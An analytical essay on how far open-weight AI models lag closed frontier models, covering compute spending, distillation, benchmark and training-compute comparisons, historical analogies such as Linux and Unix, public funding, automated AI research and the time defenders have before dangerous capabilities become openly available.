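Developers of open models have far less computing power than the leading closed laboratories and need some way to make up for it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

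One way for open-weight developers to catch up is to invent better methods. A laboratory with few chips has a strong reason to save computing power, and DeepSeek found a way to greatly reduce the memory a model needs to process long texts. But a closed laboratory can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same method. It can also test more ideas, because it has more computing power and AI laboratories use most of theirs for experiments, and it can pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore doubts that followers innovate faster than leaders.

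Developers of open models can also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories built their own within months. OpenAI had not published its method, but it had shown that the approach worked, so competitors knew what to work on. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Researchers who change jobs also take know-how with them, though they move in both directions.

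Copying a method still takes time. If a follower understood a new closed model perfectly on the day it came out and took three months to train its own, it would finish at least three months behind. It would avoid that delay only if it had learned about the method earlier or had already started work on the same idea independently.

Lambert thinks people overlook another way that followers catch up, which is by buying training environments. An environment is a simulated task with an automatic way to score the result, such as a broken program that the model has to repair. The model tries many times, and training reinforces whatever worked. Leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and the companies that build them later sell them to followers at a steep discount. Followers can then train their models on the same skills, but only after the leaders have had a head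 start.

### Distillation

Distillation attracts the most attention. The follower sends a closed model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower's model learns more from good answers that show their steps than from bare results. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil much of R1's reasoning ability into another model.

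DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family by training them on R1's outputs, then tested them on mathematics problems (MATH) and on GPQA Diamond. A model's "active parameters" are the ones it uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
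| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score in mathematics, but on the science questions it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A follower that distils a narrow skill may therefore look much closer to the frontier than it is.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. The follower's model still needs practice by trial and error to become good at long tasks, and a leader can stop selling access to its best model. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, expects that new rules against distillation would not decide how open and closed models compare. That seems plausible because followers have many other ways to learn, though nobody has yet seen how they would do without distillation.

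### Similar scores with a tenth of the computing

These savings show up in Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The table pairs closed models with later open ones that scored similarly on Epoch's index.

| Closed model | Operations | Score | Open model | Operations | Score | Compute ratio | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 | 8 | 3 months |
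| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 11 | Almost 6 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 86 | Between 6 and 7 months |

Epoch AI marks the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so the comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 is the most reliable. The ratio of 86 is probably due more to Grok 4, which Epoch AI considers inefficient for its size, than to Kimi. The 2-point difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 is well within the margin of error.

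Better methods have helped all developers, and a follower benefits from them just by training its model later. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4, from March 2023, with only about a quarter of the training compute.

The ratios make followers look more efficient than they are. They count the training of the finished model but not the earlier experiments, which cost MiniMax and Zhipu much more. If a follower used distillation, the ratios also leave out the cost of training the closed model whose outputs it trained on. And if the open model scores similarly but is less reliable in use, part of the saving came from building a worse product.

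### Models that outsiders cannot test

Nearly all published lags are measured from the day a closed model goes on sale, although its developer may have had it for months by then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5 in February, Ergo's lag at release was 289 days instead of 175.

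In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models, including GLM-5.3, were now available to attackers. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if people consider open ones dangerous. The lag would be shorter if measured from when a closed model with this ability first went on general sale.

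Open developers also have finished models that they haven't released. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish its weights until November. To compare the laboratories' skill, we would need to know when each one finished training its models, which they rarely disclose. A hacker or a small company can use a model's capabilities outside the developer's control from the date the weights are published.

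A closed laboratory may also lengthen the lag itself by holding back a model. Other developers can't distil the model without access to it, while the laboratory's own researchers can use it to develop the next one. Epoch AI thinks the advantage from this internal use was noticeable but not decisive in April 2026, and expects it to grow.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each era. In the first, Llama 3.1 caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the second, R1's May 2025 version caught up with o1-preview in 8.5 months, and in the third, Kimi K2.6 caught up with Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

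That is only three observations, and the last depends on which closed model they choose. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their agent tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. The leaders were also releasing models faster. According to the article, the average time between leading closed releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Open models caught up sooner in months, but the leaders were just as many releases ahead by then. (Each new release may have been a smaller step.)

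Extrapolating a trend is even riskier. In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) projected that the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index would reach zero on that date. The prediction was partly a joke, because the average lag across 18 measures had stayed flat at just under five months. Most of the improvement was in coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind, though on a different index.

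Mozilla's data allow a similar forecast. In its fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones, whose lead of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling. At those rates the lead would disappear after

0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

or in about the summer of 2027. This assumes that both rates hold, and the closed rate could easily change with the next new method.

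Progress in closing the gap can be uneven, as it has been in hacking. AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by July 2026. But the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made a large jump in April, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat it as quickly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after the closed model came out, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held.

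Other evidence suggests a growing lag. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, although so small a difference could easily be due to which models appeared in those five months. In the comparison of 17 tests, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025, then grew on both public and private tests.

Lambert expects American closed laboratories to pull clearly ahead. The work that customers will pay most for is moving from coding towards fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where much less training material is public. Closed laboratories also have many more people using their agents for real jobs, and can learn from what goes wrong. But Lambert admits in Interconnects that he is surprised their advantage in computing power had not produced a growing lead by mid-2026.

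Together, the measurements are consistent with a lag that has risen and fallen by a few months since 2024 without a clear trend. Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 is very close to the 64 days for K3.1 Pro more than two years later.

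## Which historical lessons apply to frontier AI

Open-weight models have stayed within a few months of closed ones. In his letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg predicted more than that. He expected open models to take the lead, and his argument from Linux has five steps:

1. Computer makers spent heavily on closed versions of Unix, and few people expected anything else to match them.
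2. Developers chose Linux because it cost less and they could change its code.
3. As more people used and changed it, Linux became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix.
4. Developers will choose open AI models for the same reasons, and the models will improve in the same way.
5. Open models will therefore overtake closed ones.

Zuckerberg saw signs that open models had begun to catch up with closed ones. He noted that Llama 2 had only matched an older generation of closed models in 2023, while Llama 3 was competing with the best a year later. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

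Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, and Meta kept its next flagship closed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Meta's plans in April 2026 as a hedge, open enough to win over developers but closed where the biggest models might give it an edge. But one company's failure doesn't refute the argument. Step 3 simplifies the history, because companies such as IBM paid for much of the work on Linux, but Linux did overtake commercial Unix on servers. The weak point is step 4, which requires a model to get better because outsiders use it.

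### Can outsiders improve a model?

In their reply that October, Nobel and colleagues argued that outsiders can neither merge improvements into a set of weights nor rebuild the model without its training data. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, but they have to do so again whenever the developer releases a new version. According to the article, they also can't change the architecture, the way the parts of the network fit together, with the weights alone. Someone who wanted a medical model that better remembers a patient's history would have to ask the original developer for it or start from scratch.

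They also expected training costs to leave control with a few large companies. They compared this to Chromium, Google's open source browser code. Microsoft's Edge and several other browsers use it, which gives Google a lot of influence over how the web develops.

Two years later, the claim about merging still holds, but the claim about architecture was too strong. In 2025 Nvidia turned Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, into a 253-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. It removed or shrank some of the layers, then trained the result further without Meta's original data. This took a rich company with plenty of chips.

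Developers also reuse each other's methods. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes how the South Korean company Upstage built its Solar Open 2 with an attention design from Moonshot's Kimi. Attention is the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. Cisco started from a small IBM model and trained it for security work. This reuse looks more like chip companies reading each other's papers than like Linux, where contributors keep improving one shared kernel.

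Training costs also fell further than the reply suggested. Taboga cites an estimate of $5.6 million to train the base model behind DeepSeek's R1, compared with $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1. The DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, so no newcomer could have built the model for that amount. But the lower training cost helps explain why several companies now release strong open models, and why Meta does not control the field, as Nobel and colleagues feared it would.

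People use open models heavily. Fireworks, which runs them for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

However, heavy use improves an open model less than it improved Linux. A Linux user who found a fault could report it or submit a fix. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer usually learns nothing from that use. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this feedback as stranded, because each host keeps its own. Closed laboratories collect their users' feedback in one place. They also learn from open source programmers, who often write their code with closed tools such as Claude Code and correct the model's mistakes as they go.

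### Public money

Tan and colleagues conclude that open AI needs support from public institutions, because companies can stop releasing models or tighten their licences whenever they like, and volunteers can't pay for training. Running a model, adapting it to other languages, testing it and collecting feedback also cost money. They propose that governments fund all of this and that universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations do the work, as with other public infrastructure.

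Public projects have sometimes matched private ones. The non-profit LAION used public supercomputers to train openCLIP, a family of models that match pictures to text. According to Tan and colleagues, such community-built models were as good as similar closed ones when they came out, and people have downloaded openCLIP more than 60 million times. But such models are far cheaper to train than a leading language model.

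OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, is a harder test. It recently received more than 10 million hours of processor time on four public supercomputers. If each processor does about 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that comes to

10⁷ hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of early 2026. But the group's experiments also have to fit within the same allowance, and its processors are spread over four machines. Its models so far are small and, as Tan and colleagues admit, unremarkable next to Qwen or DeepSeek.

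The larger sums of public money now planned could sustain a good open model if companies lost interest, but they could not pay for a lead over the closed laboratories. O'Reilly reports that Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and charities, has about $400 million so far of a planned $2.5 billion over five years. Anthropic spent about four times the full $2.5 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

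Tan and colleagues take seriously the objection that public technology projects are often slow and badly run, and answer it with successes such as GPS and the internet. But neither project had to keep up with competitors who released something better every few months.

### What each way of catching up needed

The table compares the ways in which followers caught up in the past with the situation in AI.

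| Way of catching up | What it needed | Does AI meet the condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding to a stable interface | A description of what the product must do | Partly | The format of requests is easy to copy, but no manual lists the right answers |
| Many contributors | Work that people can divide and merge | Not for weights | Contributors mostly improve the software around a model, which helps closed models too |
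| Shared funding | Companies that can build one thing together | Rarely | Each laboratory pays for its own training runs |
| Rediscovery from published science | Outsiders who can find and check the answer | Partly | Many people have ideas, but testing them properly takes a lot of computing |
| Copying a finished product | Access to the product, and enough time before the next one | Partly | Outsiders can buy a model's answers but can't inspect it, and its owner can withdraw it |
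| Affordable production | Equipment that followers can buy | For copies, but not for most new models | Downloading weights is cheap, but training near the frontier takes thousands of advanced chips |

A stable interface helps open models win customers. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. But programmers rewriting Unix's tools could also use its manuals to tell when they had succeeded. A new version of "sort" was finished when it put lines in the right order. AI developers have something similar for code, because a computer can run a program and check the result. Legal advice and business plans are much harder to check automatically, which may be one reason open models have caught up further in coding than in professional work.

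Contributors to open source AI have plenty of work to do, but little of it involves model weights. O'Reilly quotes the programmer Addy Osmani, who says the people he works with constantly rewrite a model's harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory, but almost none of them change its weights. Current AI has counted more than 24,600 open source AI projects. Most such software works with any model, open or closed, so a better open harness doesn't help open models catch up.

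Unix shows that contributors need usable source code more than they need a free licence. AT&T charged universities between $150 and $800 for Unix, according to Kelkar's *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* (2026). The universities were able to change the code on computers they already owned. But few universities own enough chips to retrain a leading AI model, even with all its data.

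Openness should still speed up small improvements. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models contests in which people try to beat a record. Anyone can slightly improve the best solution if it is public, but if its owner hides it, everyone else needs a larger improvement to beat the record. The model therefore predicts faster progress in open contests, other things being equal. They are not equal in AI, because closed laboratories can study every open model and also build on their own hidden ones.

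Rediscovery worked well in cryptography partly because ideas were easy to check. Anyone could test Cocks's method by hand with the primes 5 and 7. In AI, a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so an outsider who can't train a large model may never find out how good their idea is.

Copying frontier models has the same timing problem that AMD had with Intel's chips. If the leaders release a new model every 51 days, a follower that waits for each release and then spends three months training a copy will finish each copy after a newer model is out.

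### A product that keeps changing

It helped Linux developers that an operating system's main jobs changed slowly. Commands from the 1970s, such as "sort" and "awk", are still in the POSIX standard. Linux took twelve years to match DTrace, and administrators still wanted its features by then. By contrast, most paying customers in 2026 would have little interest in an AI model that only matched the best of 2024.

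A model by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how much this matters. A follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the leader advances at speed v, the gap G changes each month by

v − a − δG

The gap stops changing when this is zero, so it settles at

G = (v − a) ÷ δ

The lag is then the gap, G, divided by the leader's rate of progress, v. As an example with invented values, if the leader gains 2 points a month on some index, the follower's own research adds 0.4 points a month, and learning closes 20% of the gap each month, the gap settles at 8 points and the lag at four months. That lag is close to what Epoch AI has measured.

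| Leader's gain per month | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 18 points | 4.5 months |
| 2 points | 8 points | 4 months |
| 1 point | 3 points | 3 months |
| 0.4 points | 0 | 0 |

Even when the leader moves ten times as fast as the follower could alone, the follower is only 4.5 months behind, because it always has a lot to learn from the leader. This may be why the lag between open and closed AI models has changed so little while the closed ones sped up. The gap closes only if the leader slows to the speed of the follower's own research. Commercial Unix vendors that left known bugs in their utilities for years had slowed at least that much, but the leading AI laboratories show no sign of slowing to that speed.

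AI may still mature in some uses before others. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that models from 2026 were closer to the top of Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, than models from earlier years. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic on OpenRouter. A model 150 points behind should still win about 30% of votes against the leader, so many people barely notice the difference on ordinary questions. A company that only needs its emails sorted can use an open model even if it is behind the frontier. Linux had this kind of success, but it doesn't make open models more capable than closed ones.

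### AI that does AI research

A good operating system helps programmers write the next one, but AI models increasingly do the work of building their successors themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. If a better model does better research, the laboratory that has it can build the next one sooner, and a small lead could grow by itself.

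Whether progress would keep accelerating depends partly on how quickly good ideas run out. Economists describe this with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. In a simple version of the model, AI does all the research, and making the software twice as efficient doubles the amount of research it can do. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each takes 79% as long as the last, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, so it slows down. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, if nothing else got in the way.

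If progress were ten times faster than it is today, the same four-month lag would put the leader ahead by as much progress as now takes more than three years.

Chan and colleagues name several possible obstacles to such an acceleration, including the need for computing power to run experiments. The evidence on this obstacle is mixed. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the available data suggest that better software alone could not set off the acceleration. Models also still fail at some research tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 could not find some faults that experienced researchers had found within hours or days.

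Followers can also use AI in their own research, by downloading the best open model or paying for a closed one. If they get each generation of AI researcher four months after the leader, they can in principle repeat the leader's progress with a constant four-month lag, though the gap in ability would grow.

This reply is convincing only if followers also have enough chips. DeepSeek can currently make up for some of its shortage of computing power with talented people. But when AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI is as good as the best human researchers, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of them. A follower with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many. Automation would therefore make it harder for followers to offset a shortage of chips with human talent.

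Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in posts quoted by Willison (2026), accused Anthropic of using its best model for frontier research while trying to stop others from doing so, and said this would increase the imbalance of power. In Gan's model, less access means a smaller δ. If followers closed 10% of the gap each month instead of 20%, the gap in the example above would double to 16 points and the lag would double to eight months.

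Keeping their best models secret costs the leading AI companies revenue, though. Whitfill, who doubts that self-improving AI would secure their position, points out that competitors can learn from the models' answers if the companies sell access. To avoid that, the companies have to earn money from weaker models or from products that AI has made.

Published comparisons do not yet show closed labs extending their lead by using AI to speed up their research. Open models remained a few months behind closed ones in 2026, within the usual range, while AI took over much more of Anthropic's research. But those comparisons leave out unreleased models, where such a lead would appear first, and the change at Anthropic was only months old.

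### One forecast, worked three ways

Suppose a closed model does something new in December 2026, such as repairing a large program that no earlier model could. Our estimate of when an open-weight model will do the same depends heavily on which historical example we base it on.

| Reference case | Time it took | Open model matches in | Assumption behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and fast web serving | About 14 months | February 2028 | Somebody starts and pays for the work immediately |
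| Public rediscovery of encryption based on factoring | 3 years 4 months | April 2030 | Outsiders get no clues |
| SMIC and TSMC's 7-nanometre chips | About 5 years | December 2031 | Followers can't buy the best equipment |

These answers are almost four years apart, and each depends heavily on its assumption. Linux took twelve years to match DTrace because nobody made it a priority, and the same delay would put the open model at the end of 2038. In cryptography, RSA followed ten months after Diffie and Hellman publicly suggested the idea, and a ten-month delay would put the open model in October 2027. SMIC still hasn't matched TSMC's 5-nanometre process after six years, so that case gives no date.

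The Linux case fits AI fairly well if we assume that work on the open version starts immediately, because several companies already spend heavily on matching each new closed model. The slow cryptography case fits badly because once a laboratory has shown something is possible, others know what to look for. The ten months after Diffie and Hellman's proposal are therefore a better guide than the years of secrecy.

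The chip case is relevant if the new ability takes far more computing power than followers have. But unlike SMIC's task, theirs gets easier while they wait, because better methods reduce the computing needed. Suppose the leader used R times as much computing as a follower can afford. If the follower's computing grows by a factor of g each year and the amount needed falls by a factor of e, the wait in years is

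log R ÷ log (g × e)

With R = 10, g = 4 and e = 3, the wait is about 11 months. If export controls stopped the follower's computing from growing at all, the wait would be about 25 months. If the amount needed didn't fall either, the follower would never catch up. Recent followers have done better than these invented rates imply. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in less than six months with an estimated eleventh of the computing, probably because its developers could also learn from other companies' methods and models.

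If an open model follows after three to seven months, the usual lag in AI, it will arrive between March and July 2027, earlier than any of the dates based on historical cases. Open-weight developers are usually working on similar ideas before the closed model comes out, whereas the historical followers often started late. Arrival in 2028 or later becomes more likely if the leaders stop selling their best models or if the new ability depends on a huge increase in computing.

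### Time to prepare defences

After a dangerous closed model is released, people who defend against misuse have only a short time to prepare before an equally capable open model is available. Until then, the closed model's developer can limit misuse by refusing harmful requests, watching for suspicious customers and withdrawing the model. Those safeguards can't stop people from misusing the open model.

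A condition that Gan uses for arms agreements also applies here. Noticing a danger and responding to it must take less time than the follower needs to catch up. Suppose testers take two months to discover that a new closed model can attack hospital software. The software's makers then take a month to write repairs, and hospitals take six months to install them. If an open model catches up after five months, some hospitals are exposed for four months. The makers could avoid this if the laboratory let them use the model four months before its release, as long as this didn't also help the open developers.

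Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders a head start of about five months. Lambert (2026) called the alarm about an open-weight equivalent of Mythos misguided and warned that broad restrictions could make cybersecurity worse. Defenders can use open models too, but they still need time to install fixes.

How much a short lag matters depends on the kind of threat. Chan and colleagues point out that defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws about as quickly as attackers find them. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. A five-month lag may be enough time to repair an important program, but it is very little time to prepare for a new disease.

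Stopping work on closed models would give defenders some time, but less with each month the pause lasts. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. If both sides agree to stop but continue to build data centres, a follower that breaks the agreement after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that breaks it after two years needs only 5.7. A defence plan that takes ten months would work at the start of such a pause but would be too slow a year later.
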